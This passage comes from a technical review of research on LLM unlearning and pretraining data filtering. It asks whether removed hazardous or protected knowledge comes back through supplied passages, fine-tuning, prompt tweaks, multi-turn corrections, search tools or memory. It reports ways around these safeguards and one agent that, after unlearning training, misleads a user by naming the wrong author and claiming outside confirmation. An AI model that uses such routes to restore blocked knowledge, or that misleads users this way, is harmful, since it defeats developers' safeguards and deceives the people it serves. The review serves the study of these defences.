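Circuit breaking is also easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to simulate a company adapting a downloaded model to its own documents. The circuit-broken models' closed-book biology scores soon rose again, though the training text had not been chosen to teach hazardous biology. The knowledge was still in the weights, and a little ordinary training undid the scrambling that hid it. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged because they had no hidden knowledge to recover. A company that fine-tunes a model this way could therefore remove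 circuit breaking by accident, but not filtering.

No defence or combination of defences in the study held when retraining and supplied passages were combined.

### Supplying a passage compared with retraining

Filtering resisted training on the removed material much better than it resisted supplied passages. The team fine-tuned the models on two passes through the full WMDP-Bio forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but at the end they still did noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering "tamper-resistant" in the sense that this gap remained, but they don't expect it to withstand unlimited good data.

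The WMDP-Bio questions come from these same papers. After two passes of fine-tuning on the papers, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, while on the other test a single abstract in the prompt brought them almost level. Fine-tuning adjusts billions of weights slightly for each document, and a particular fact may leave little trace, whereas the prompt contains the fact word for word. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. An abstract helps with the question it answers, but someone has to find it first. A fine-tuned model needs no document and may have learned something about the whole subject.

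The choice of training material also matters. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 filtered-out documents that the classifier rated most hazardous. The models learned less from these than from the same number of tokens of expert-chosen papers. The team thinks that good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, since anyone equipped to run 100 training steps can run several thousand. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

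The team also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers sometimes raised the WMDP-Bio score. The team suspects the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

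Later work casts doubt on how durable filtering is. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the released strong-filter and unfiltered models. They also found that the filtered model, as released, learned more slowly. After the same short training, it scored 45% on held-out questions, against 60% for the unfiltered model. But a network's weights can be changed without changing its outputs, and such changes can make fine-tuning faster or slower. After one such change, the filtered model nearly caught up on the questions it trained on, though it still trailed somewhat on the held-out ones. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

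Rosati and colleagues conclude that the missing information may not be what slowed the filtered model's relearning. They also prove that missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning, by constructing a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers but learns them in one training step. Their experiments covered one pair of models and a much shorter training run than the original 10,000 steps, so they don't show that the filtered model's advantage disappears at every training length.

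The measure of recovery also makes a large difference. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, then measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. After filtering alone, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, whereas 305 million tokens failed to close the gap in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different tests, as well as different models and subjects. A model may quickly pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict their wording better, without learning the particular facts that an exam tests.

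Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger treatment, adding one step every 50 training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover, some 20 times as many as after filtering alone. It also recovered more slowly than a model trained with the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which hides individual words and phrases instead of dropping whole documents. A model trained with the extra steps is worse at predicting medical text in general, so it might also be worse at using a medical passage in its prompt. That would make it more like circuit breaking than filtering, but an open-book test would be needed to find out.

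### Filtered protein models

Developers also filter the training data of models that work with biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain from the others. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

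Filtering worked better on the larger models. One test measured how well each model's predictions about the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally. Most of the loss that filtering caused on viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses.

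Retraining on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars; smaller models cost less. These figures exclude the work of collecting the data, but most protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues also calculate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars for someone who already had the papers, so resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning adds little financial protection.

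Training on permitted data also restored some of the ability. When the team trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap. The unfiltered model improved too and stayed ahead. Wikipedia articles had no such effect on the filtered language models, but they don't teach virology, whereas data on mutations in any protein trains a model on the same task as the viral test.

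These results measure how long the effect of filtering lasts once somebody changes the weights. They don't show whether documents can restore what filtering removed, because the models take protein sequences as input and can't read a paper about a virus, and Maiwald and colleagues tested only retraining. The team lists this among its limitations. It suspects that filtering would be less effective for protein models that look up related sequences while running, citing the open-book result from *Deep Ignorance*.

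### How far the open-book result reaches

The open-book finding still rests on the original team's experiment. Other researchers have used the released models for different purposes. Rosati and colleagues studied retraining, and *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) includes a *Deep Ignorance* model in a study of whether safety learned in pretraining can be passed on to other models. Repeating the open-book test would be cheap compared with the original project, because the filtered and unfiltered models are already trained and free to download.

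The models limit what repeating the experiment could show, because they are base models, trained only to continue text. According to EleutherAI, they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so structured tests suit them best. A researcher can't sensibly give one a set of papers and ask for a plan. The evidence is therefore limited to multiple-choice questions with four options, which serve as proxies for hazardous knowledge but don't contain it.

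Larger models are generally better at using long and difficult passages, so a current filtered model would probably gain at least as much from an abstract as these small ones did. But answering multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt is one of the easiest uses of a document, so a high score doesn't show that the model could have explained the finding, noticed an error in it or applied it to a new case.

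The finding also concerns knowledge, and filtering works differently for behaviour that requires little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. With no examples in the prompt, the filtered model scored 0.00 for complying with harmful requests and the unfiltered one scored 0.16. Adding examples of harmful answers to the prompt brought the behaviour back in the filtered model, which then scored 0.85, higher than the unfiltered model's 0.67.

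## Experiments on unlearned models given the removed facts

Filtered models could answer from an abstract in their prompt, but circuit-broken models could not. Most unlearning methods differ from both filtering and circuit-breaking, so they need to be tested separately. Peng and colleagues tested unlearning methods on TOFU's invented authors and found that the loss of contextual utility, the ability to use removed facts when the prompt supplies them, varies widely between methods.

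### With the answer in the prompt

The team used two models trained to follow instructions, Google's Gemma-2B-IT (about 2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (8 billion). They trained each model on all 200 authors and then had it unlearn ten of them, which gave 200 test questions. They compared six unlearning methods: gradient ascent; NPO; RMU; gradient difference, which adds a retain term to gradient ascent; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a refusal over the forgotten answer; and UNDIAL, which gives the model new target answers for the forget set.

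In the open-book test, the prompt contained TOFU's own answer to the question, labelled as context, followed by the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each reply 1 if it conveyed the essential facts and 0 if it did not. A human grader agreed with 97.5% of its scores on a sample of 120 replies. The test is about as easy as an open-book test can be, because the context is just the answer, in a sentence or two.

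Unlearning cut Gemma's open-book score by 15.5% to 100%. RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference brought it to nearly zero, while NPO and UNDIAL reduced it least. On Qwen, UNDIAL did little harm, and the other five methods cut the score by 13.4% to 100%. Assuming the untreated models scored about 1 when given the answer, the restored share for NPO was roughly 0.8 on both models, and for RMU it was 0 on Gemma and 0.05 on Qwen.

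One question was about Al-Kuwaiti's French writing, and the prompt included the sentence about his years in Kuwait City. Gemma produced a long string of "den" after RMU and only the word "patrie", French for homeland, after DPO. Of the six methods, Gemma answered correctly only after UNDIAL.

Some of the failures were harder to spot than a string of "den". Another passage stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, but after NPO, Gemma wrote that she grew up in Tokyo and went on to describe Japan's geology. A user would have to check the passage to catch the mistake.

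The fictional authors in TOFU have no connection to each other, so the team repeated the test on PISTOL, a dataset of sales contracts that link companies to one another. They had Gemma unlearn the contracts between one pair of companies, and separately those between another pair. Open-book scores for the first and second pairs were 0.65 and 0.75 with NPO, and 0.25 and 0.00 with RMU.

### Why the methods block supplied facts

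Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to the forget term F, which penalizes the forgotten content regardless of where the model gets it. Gradient ascent and gradient difference lower the probability of the correct answer as far as training allows. This also changes how the model represents the words in the forget set, so the model processes them badly when they appear in a passage.

NPO applies the same pressure more gently. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give a form of its forget term that simplifies to:

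F = (2/β) · log(1 + (p_now / p_before)^β)

Here p_now is the probability that the current model assigns to the forgotten answer after the question, and p_before is the probability from the original model. The number β controls how quickly training pushes less against the answer as p_now falls. The formula includes only the question and the answer, so the model learns that this answer is a bad continuation of this question. It isn't trained to make an exception when a passage supports the answer.

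RMU acts on the activations inside the network:

F = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set

Here h is the activation, u is the fixed random direction, and c sets the distance along u. If a passage contains Al-Kuwaiti's name, the activations there also move towards u, and the later layers receive something close to noise.

UNDIAL relabels the forget set with adjusted probabilities for each token and trains the model towards those, so the model learns to give a different answer instead of being penalized directly for the original one. Peng and colleagues think this is why UNDIAL leaves the model's ability to read supplied text mostly intact. But UNDIAL also removes less knowledge, and its closed-book scores stayed above those of a model retrained without the data on the ten authors.

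This account comes from reading the objectives, and Peng and colleagues leave a fuller theory to later work. Dang and colleagues offer some experimental support. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget set, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Compared with the model before unlearning, accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% after RMU and two variants of it, and by 43.3% after six preference-based methods, including versions of NPO and DPO.

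Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger word. In their account, unlearning plants a backdoor by accident, with the forgotten terms as triggers. They also argue that RMU and the preference methods do the same thing underneath. If ℓ(z) is the model's loss when its internal state is z, then adding small random noise with variance μ to that state gives, on average,

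loss with noise ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) · tr(H)

where H is a matrix describing how the loss curves around z, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The team assumes that the loss curves upwards, which makes tr(H) positive, so the noise raises the loss just as gradient ascent does. The equation only runs in one direction, however. It doesn't follow that every method that raises the loss does so by adding something like noise.

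### A third term for supplied facts

To repair the damage, Peng and colleagues add a context term to the usual objective. In the notation used earlier:

J(θ) = a · F(θ) + b · R(θ) + c · C(θ)

C(θ) = average of KL( p_θ(reply | question, passage) ‖ p_original(reply | question, passage) )

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical, so the term C is small when the unlearned model, given a question and its passage, responds as the original model would. The forget term still penalizes the same answer when there is no passage. The extra computation is modest, since the developer can run the original model on these prompts once and store its outputs.

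The table shows Gemma's scores with and without the context term. It includes two more methods: SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem.

| Method | Closed-book | Open-book | Closed-book, with context term | Open-book, with context term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
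| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| PDU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The mean open-book score across RMU, NPO and UNDIAL rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. For RMU alone, the score on Qwen rose from 0.05 to 0.97. The models' scores on other material hardly changed.

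Without the context term, the methods that forgot the facts most thoroughly were also the worst at using them when the prompt supplied them. Adding the term can avoid this trade-off. RMU with the term scores 0.01 closed-book, where the model must recall the facts, and 0.99 open-book, where the prompt contains them.

NPO's closed-book score worsened slightly, rising by 0.06 on both models. The team tried six weights for the context term and chose among those that kept this score within 0.06 of the plain method's, a limit they had set in advance.

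The near-perfect open-book scores are also partly due to the training. The context term uses the forget-set questions paired with their answers, which is the same format as the main test. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote each answer as a longer paragraph with extra and sometimes invented details, the score for RMU with the context term dropped from 0.99 to 0.61. It was 0.35 when the prompt contained the correct sentence and five contradictory ones. Plain RMU stayed at or near zero throughout. Some of the decline must come from the harder passages, and running the untreated model on them would show how much.

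### What different developers want

Peng and colleagues restrict their work to content that is "benign but protected", such as a customer's personal records or chapters of a copyrighted book. For a developer who has to erase such content, plain RMU has a serious fault that the context term fixes.

A developer worried about biological weapons would want the model to be unable to use a virology paper even when given it. If RMU prevents that use, it does something that filtering can't. Adding the context term would remove this protection and leave the model like a filtered one, which can't recall the paper but can use it when it is supplied. Whether a high open-book score counts as a success therefore depends on the developer's goal, and a paper that reports only "contextual utility restored" assumes that the developer wants the model to use the documents it is given.

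For privacy and copyright, the natural target is for the unlearned model to score about as well on open-book questions, with the record supplied, as a model retrained without the data. Closed-book testing needs more than the benchmark's own questions. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing them is limited evidence that the information is inaccessible, and that researchers should try other ways of extracting it. For copyright, a user who pastes in the first page of a novel may fairly ask for a summary, but the model shouldn't continue with the second page from memory. Neither of Peng's tests covers this case.

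A developer concerned about hazardous knowledge needs the open-book score on hazardous questions to be low, even when the facts appear in a paraphrase, in lecture notes or in a long document with other material. The developer also needs to know what else the model can no longer process. Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring this because, as *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out, they test forgetting on one set of questions and usefulness on another, unrelated set. A model that refuses to process anything about viruses could pass both.

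### Removal or suppression

When an unlearned model fails even with the passage in front of it, the failure is evidence that unlearning has done something other than remove the knowledge. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that the standard for unlearning is a model trained without the forget set, and that methods which merely suppress or overwrite answers should go by other names. A model trained without Al-Kuwaiti's biography would have no trouble reading it, just as the filtered models could read their abstracts, so the string of "den" means that RMU has made the passage harder for the model to use.

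When an unlearned model fails to use a fact supplied in its context, researchers can't tell from that failure whether the model still stores the fact. The unlearning method could have impaired the model's ability to use the supplied fact with or without erasing the stored knowledge. To find out, researchers have to test for residual knowledge without supplying the answer.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recovered some lost answers by changing only the prompt. They deleted the words of a question one at a time to see which ones the answer depended on. Models that had lost an answer after unlearning often gave less weight to the words that had mattered before. They then added a short instruction to focus on those words, such as "Northern" in a question about a place. Across six unlearning methods and three kinds of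 material, including WMDP's biology questions, this restored roughly a third to a half of the lost answers on average.

Those figures probably overstate what an ordinary user could recover, because the team found the important words by querying the original model and then tried different combinations of them. On four-option questions, repeated attempts will sometimes hit the right answer by luck. The method also recovered many answers to questions about news articles and the Harry Potter books, where luck is a much weaker explanation because the model had to write the answer itself.

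*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested unlearned models on the WMDP-Bio questions. After each wrong answer, Pan and Wang told the model that it was wrong and removed the option it had chosen. Random guessing among the remaining three options would be correct 33% of the time. Llama-3-8B scored 25% in the first round after either gradient ascent or NPO, the rate expected from guessing. On the second try it got 68% right after gradient ascent and 60% after NPO, showing that the knowledge was still there. This may be because the models had learned to give the same letter to nearly every question, so removing that letter allowed the remaining knowledge to affect their answers.

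After RMU, Llama got 37% right on the second try and another model, Zephyr-7B, got 35%, both close to guessing. Pan and Wang doubt that this reflects deeper erasure, because the RMU models had also become unresponsive. When told its answer was wrong but still given all four options, Llama after RMU changed its answer only 18% of the time, while the untreated Llama almost always did. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO at higher learning rates also recovered less and stopped reacting to corrections. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which weak unlearning leaves answers recoverable and strong unlearning damages the model generally.

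In their other experiment, Pan and Wang had the models answer several questions in conversation before the test question. After gradient ascent or NPO, Llama tended to answer the hazardous biology questions more accurately even when the earlier questions were about an unrelated subject and the conversation contained none of the missing facts. So if a researcher gives such a model a virology abstract and its score rises, some of the gain may come simply from having more text in the prompt.

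The gains that Peng and colleagues measured for NPO and UNDIAL have the same ambiguity, which a never-exposed control model would help settle.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) try to detect suppressed knowledge without extracting it. They give a model a question that names a subject, then the same question without the name, and subtract one resulting internal state from the other. For Harry Potter, which the models learned about in training, the differences from many questions point in similar directions. For the fictional writers in TOFU, who were absent from the models' training data, the differences scatter. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered differences revealed less of the removed knowledge when the prompt included material meant to elicit it. The rank correlation was moderate, about −0.5, and for other kinds of attack the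 relationship could be reversed.

The measure may also be unreliable for RMU. If unlearning shifts a subject's activations at random, the differences could scatter as they do in a model that never learned the subject, even though the facts remain in other parts of the network.

### Whether the block lasts

Stopping a model from using supplied facts only helps prevent misuse if people can't easily get around the block. In the tests above, RMU held up fairly well against prompting alone. Models unlearned with RMU stayed near chance when Pan and Wang pressed them to correct themselves, and Peng's paraphrased and noisy passages didn't help them either. NPO offers much less protection, since it left most of the ability to use supplied facts intact to begin with. Chen and colleagues found that models unlearned with NPO regained much of their lost score once they had tools to look things up.

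Someone with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, and that none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Like circuit breaking, RMU redirects activations, so harmless fine-tuning may well undo it too.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives some reason to think that retrieved documents can restore removed knowledge. It fine-tuned unlearned versions of four models, with the same amount of training for each, to measure how much forgotten knowledge returned. On three of the models, the versions made with the methods that had looked best before fine-tuning recovered the most. Zephyr unlearned with RMU started near chance on questions about the forgotten knowledge and gained 28 percentage points.

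A gain like this can come from repairing a damaged model rather than from recovering knowledge. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr's general accuracy to 26%, about what guessing would give. The fine-tuning raised that to 55% and also added 17 points on the forgotten questions. *TRIAGE* attributes the second gain to the repair. The same caution would apply to an open-book test after fine-tuning, because a repaired model would read everything better, including passages that contain the removed facts.

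These scores come from questions asked without a passage, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the model can answer from one. A direct test would be to take the Gemma model that answered with a string of "den", fine-tune it on some Wikipedia articles, and give it the same question and passage again. If it then answered correctly, the block would have been temporary. That would be a bad result for a developer worried about misuse, even if fine-tuning had restored none of the model's knowledge of Al-Kuwaiti, because the user supplies the facts in the passage.

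### From invented authors to hazardous biology

TOFU's facts are harmless and quickly learned, and each is tied to an author's distinctive name, which makes them easy to target for unlearning. Hazardous biology shares nearly all its vocabulary with ordinary biology. An unlearning method might block less of it than of TOFU, because the knowledge is spread over so many documents, or might block far more than the developer intended.

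In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second problem. They used unlearning to remove WMDP's hazardous material from models, then placed a WMDP example before each of a set of harmless MMLU questions and scored only the MMLU answers. After RMU, accuracy was 56.4% without the WMDP example and 29.4% with it, where guessing would give 25%. With a version of RMU that adds latent adversarial training, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 24.6%.

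They also asked which pigment makes plants green. The RMU model answered "chlorophyll" when given the question alone, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when a preface about a biosecurity review came before it. A student who mentioned biosecurity while asking about photosynthesis would get a garbled answer, just as an attacker would.

Ling and colleagues' method redirects the activations for forgotten text towards those the model already uses for permitted text, instead of in a random direction. It scored 56.6% on ordinary questions and 43.0% after a hazardous example, which is a clear improvement for the student. But if later layers can process the redirected activations more normally, the model might also be better at using a hazardous paper, which the test doesn't measure.

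How much a forgotten term harms the answer to a nearby question depends heavily on the method and the data. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked about two TOFU authors in one prompt, one forgotten and one retained. Many methods that did well when the two kinds of question were tested separately did poorly when they were combined. *BLUR* inserted forgotten terms into MMLU questions and found that they badly hurt RMU on WMDP, while other methods on three other datasets were relatively robust. Yet Dang and colleagues, who used WMDP throughout, found the preference methods more fragile than RMU. RMU's poor results on TOFU therefore may not carry over to other methods, and NPO's better results there don't guarantee that a model unlearned with it would use a virology paper equally well.

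Ling's and Dang's experiments test whether a model can still answer a harmless question near hazardous text, not whether it can use a hazardous fact that the text supplies. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing that with their 1,000 abstracts, where circuit breaking was the treatment that blocked the answers. RMU models would probably fail on the abstracts too, given how badly they handled a question about chlorophyll. The outcome is much harder to guess for NPO and UNDIAL, which let Gemma use text about Al-Kuwaiti's fellow authors most of the time. Running the abstracts through models unlearned on WMDP would show whether they can use the supplied facts, at a small fraction of the cost of training the filtered models.

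## Tests of agents with search tools and memory

In the experiments described so far, researchers had found the right passage and put it in the prompt. An agent has to find the passage itself, so removing knowledge from the model could disrupt its search as well as its reading of the passage. A model that has learned to avoid a subject may not search for information about it at all.

### Unlearned models with a search tool

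Chen and colleagues asked unlearned models about the first 100 people in RWKU and about the Harry Potter books in MUSE. Each model answered twice, first on its own and then as an agent that could search the web, open pages and query two local databases. One database held summaries about famous people and the other passages from the Harry Potter novels, so the answer was usually easy to find.

On RWKU, a reply's score is the percentage of the reference answer's words that appear in it in the same order. Qwen-3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scored 57.7 before unlearning and 44.6 after NPO. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6, which is higher than the original model had managed without them. The original model with the same tools scored 74.6. The restored share is therefore:

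(68.6 − 44.6) ÷ (74.6 − 44.6) = 24.0 ÷ 30.0 = 0.80

The team repeated the test with other models and on MUSE, always using NPO.

| Test and model | Untreated, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | Untreated, with tools | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 0.80 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 0.82 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 0.99 |
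| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 | 0.60 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 0.92 |

NPO lowered Qwen-3-8B's score by 30 points, more than twice the 4B model's drop, but the tools still restored nearly all of the lost points.

The restored share varied somewhat with the unlearning method. On RWKU with Qwen-3-4B, it was 0.78 for rejection tuning (which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know), 0.68 for DPO and 0.53 for gradient ascent. The low figure for gradient ascent fits the damage Peng and colleagues found in their open-book tests. Chen and colleagues didn't test RMU, which might leave an agent able to find the right page but unable to use it.

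A restored share of 0.80 also includes facts that the 4B model never knew. The original model, which had nothing removed, gained 16.9 points from the tools. More than half of the 30-point gap in the denominator therefore comes from the ordinary benefit of having a search engine, and the unlearned model got most of that benefit too.

The agent software adds its own instructions to the prompt, and these might have changed the answers even without a search. To check, the team ran the unlearned 4B model in the same software with every tool switched off. The model scored 45.8, so the software accounts for 1.2 of the 24 points and the tools for the other 22.8.

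But the tools can raise a score without supplying the answer. One RWKU question is about Stephen King's birthplace and mentions his horror stories. The unlearned model gave Robert Louis Stevenson's birthplace when it had no tools. When given tools, it ran a search, reported that the results didn't give a birthplace, and then answered correctly that King was born in Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". The fact was still in the weights, and the search seems to have helped the model recall it.

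Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Revived knowledge can't explain all of the gain, because it shouldn't take a model far past what it knew before unlearning. Qwen-3-8B scored 58.2 before unlearning, and its unlearned version scored 86.0 with tools, so much of that gain must have come from reading the results.

### Training an agent not to look

Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call agentic tool unlearning. After ordinary unlearning, they train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward. Here the reward depends on a whole episode of tool use. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reads the agent's searches, the results and the final reply, and gives the episode a score:

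| What happened after a question about the forgotten subject | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent refused or gave nothing away | +1.0 |
| The reply was ambiguous but did not clearly reveal the answer | +0.3 |
| The agent looked for the answer but did not expose it | −0.5 |
| Information about the target appeared during the episode | −1.0 |
| The final reply revealed the answer | −2.0 |

An agent could get the maximum score on this scale by refusing every question. The training therefore includes questions about retained subjects, where a correct answer scores +1.0 and a needless refusal scores −1.0. It also includes 80 unrelated tasks with other tools, such as looking up an order or checking a calendar for conflicts.

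The agent attempts each question four times, and training compares each attempt with the average of the four:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that in four episodes the agent refuses once, searches once without exposing the answer, and reveals the answer twice. The rewards are 1, −0.5, −2 and −2, which average about −0.9. Training makes refusing much more likely and revealing the answer less likely. It also makes the search slightly more likely, because its reward, though negative, is above the average.

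The remedy lowered the 4B agent's RWKU score from 68.6 to 47.5, only 2.4 points above the same agent's score with its tools switched off. It lowered the RWKU score from 86.0 to 33.8 with Qwen-3-8B, and the MUSE score from 29.8 to 15.8 with the 4B model. A simpler treatment, fine-tuning the 4B agent on fixed refusals, lowered its RWKU score only to 59.9. After the remedy, the 4B agent's score on neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts related to the forgotten person that it should keep, fell from 60.6 to 55.8, while the 8B agent's score rose.

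The results also held when the team replaced several of the search tools with similar ones that the agent had not trained with. But they depend heavily on the model that assigns the rewards. With Qwen-3-8B as the judge instead of Qwen-2.5-7B, the treated 4B agent scored 60.0.

The training teaches the agent not to look up or reveal the information, although the name suggests that the agent has lost something. The agent still used a tool on 63.6% of forget questions, down from 76.6%, so much of the improvement must come from what it does with the results. For example, when asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the unlearned agent looked it up and correctly named H. P. Lovecraft. After the remedy, the agent searched a film database, which returned a different title with Lovecraft's name in it. It then named Ramsey Campbell and added that "external knowledge" confirmed this.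 The benchmark counts this reply as successful forgetting, even though it misleads the user.

The treated agent can still search and report what it finds, and a suitable instruction can bring back some of this behavior. Chen and colleagues added a line to each question telling the agent to use a tool before answering. The treated agent then searched every time and scored 59.6, slightly more than the original model had scored from its weights. An instruction to copy the tool's output exactly was nearly as effective, while three other instructions either raised the score by only about three points or lowered it. The treatment still gives some protection, since the untreated agent scored 89.9 when told to search first.

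That protection has to hold against an adversary who has the released weights and controls the prompt and the tools. His own software runs the searches, so he can read the results himself or give them to another model. He can also fine-tune the reluctance away, an attack the team didn't test. The agent is unwilling rather than unable, which matters for safety cases.

### When search lowered the score

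Another test of unlearned agents appears to contradict these results. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AUBench from TOFU's invented authors. They made two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, unlearn ten authors with each of three methods, which produced six unlearned models. The methods were gradient difference, NPO, and KL minimization, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained material.

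Each model answered questions alone, with memory, with search, and with both. In the memory condition, software found the most relevant stored notes and added them to the prompt. In the search condition, the model had to call the search tool itself, which searched a fixed collection of 800 local web pages. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the six models. F1 is twice the number of words an answer shares with the reference, divided by the total number of words in both.

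| Condition | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| With memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| With search | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| With both | 20.6 | 39.8 |

Memory raised the forget score in five of the six models. Search lowered it in all six, whereas Chen's agents had always gained from their tools.

The AUBench agents were bad at using search, so the fall from 29.7 to 12.9 doesn't show that unlearned models in general can't use it. The score for retained authors also fell by half, even though the agents were supposed to know about those authors and had pages about them to search. A working search tool should have raised that score. In Chen's experiment, search raised the NPO model's score on neighbouring facts from 52.6 to 60.6.

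Lin and colleagues recorded how often each model called the tool and how often it returned nothing. With search available, the three Qwen models gave blank answers to between 24.5% and 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, and to about the same share of those about retained authors. A blank answer scores zero, so it looks like perfect forgetting.

Blank answers explain some of the fall in scores, but not all of it. After gradient difference, Qwen left 58% of the forget questions blank and scored 4.1, so the answers it did write averaged about 9.8, well below its score of 20.9 without search. After KL minimization, it left 24.5% blank and scored 14.9, so its written answers averaged about 19.7. That is higher than its score of 16.8 without search, though it may have left the harder questions blank.

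Llama failed differently. After gradient difference or KL minimization, it called the search tool on 96% of the forget questions and never left an answer blank, but its answers were worse. Its score fell from 43.5 to 16.4 after gradient difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning had altered the model's knowledge, which then conflicted with the search results. Earlier training could also have caused the problem. All the models had first learned about TOFU's fictional authors from plain questions and answers without tool calls, which might have weakened their ability to handle search results before any unlearning.

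The team tested the original models only without tools or memory. Testing them with the search tool would show which explanation is right, and is also needed to calculate a restored share for this experiment.

A developer who chooses a model for its low closed-book score can end up with the one that reveals the most once it has notes to read. After KL minimization, one of the Qwen models had the lowest forget score of the six models when it worked alone, 16.8. With memory and search together it had the highest, 36.9, although it called the search tool on only 0.5% of the questions.

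### What was in the memory?

Whether the memory gains count as reintroduction depends on what the notes contained, and Lin and colleagues give two incompatible accounts. In the caption of their system diagram, they write that the memory and the web pages held no record of the forgotten subject. In the text, they describe building both from the same author profiles, compiled from the full TOFU dataset. They count 200 entity records and 4,000 fact records in the web collection, the same as the numbers of authors and questions in TOFU, including the forgotten ones.

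If the caption is right, the notes can't have supplied the missing facts, so the rise from 29.7 to 33.7 is not reintroduction. Notes about other authors may have helped the model recall residual knowledge. The scoring could also explain the rise. TOFU's answers resemble one another, so a model can pick up the usual phrasing from notes about other authors, and shared wording raises F1 even when the facts are wrong.

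If the text is right, the notes raised the score for forgotten authors by reintroducing the removed knowledge. The gain was surprisingly small, at 4 points compared with 22 for retained authors. In that case, unlearning would have blocked most of the benefit the models could have gained from the notes, as some methods did in Peng's experiments.

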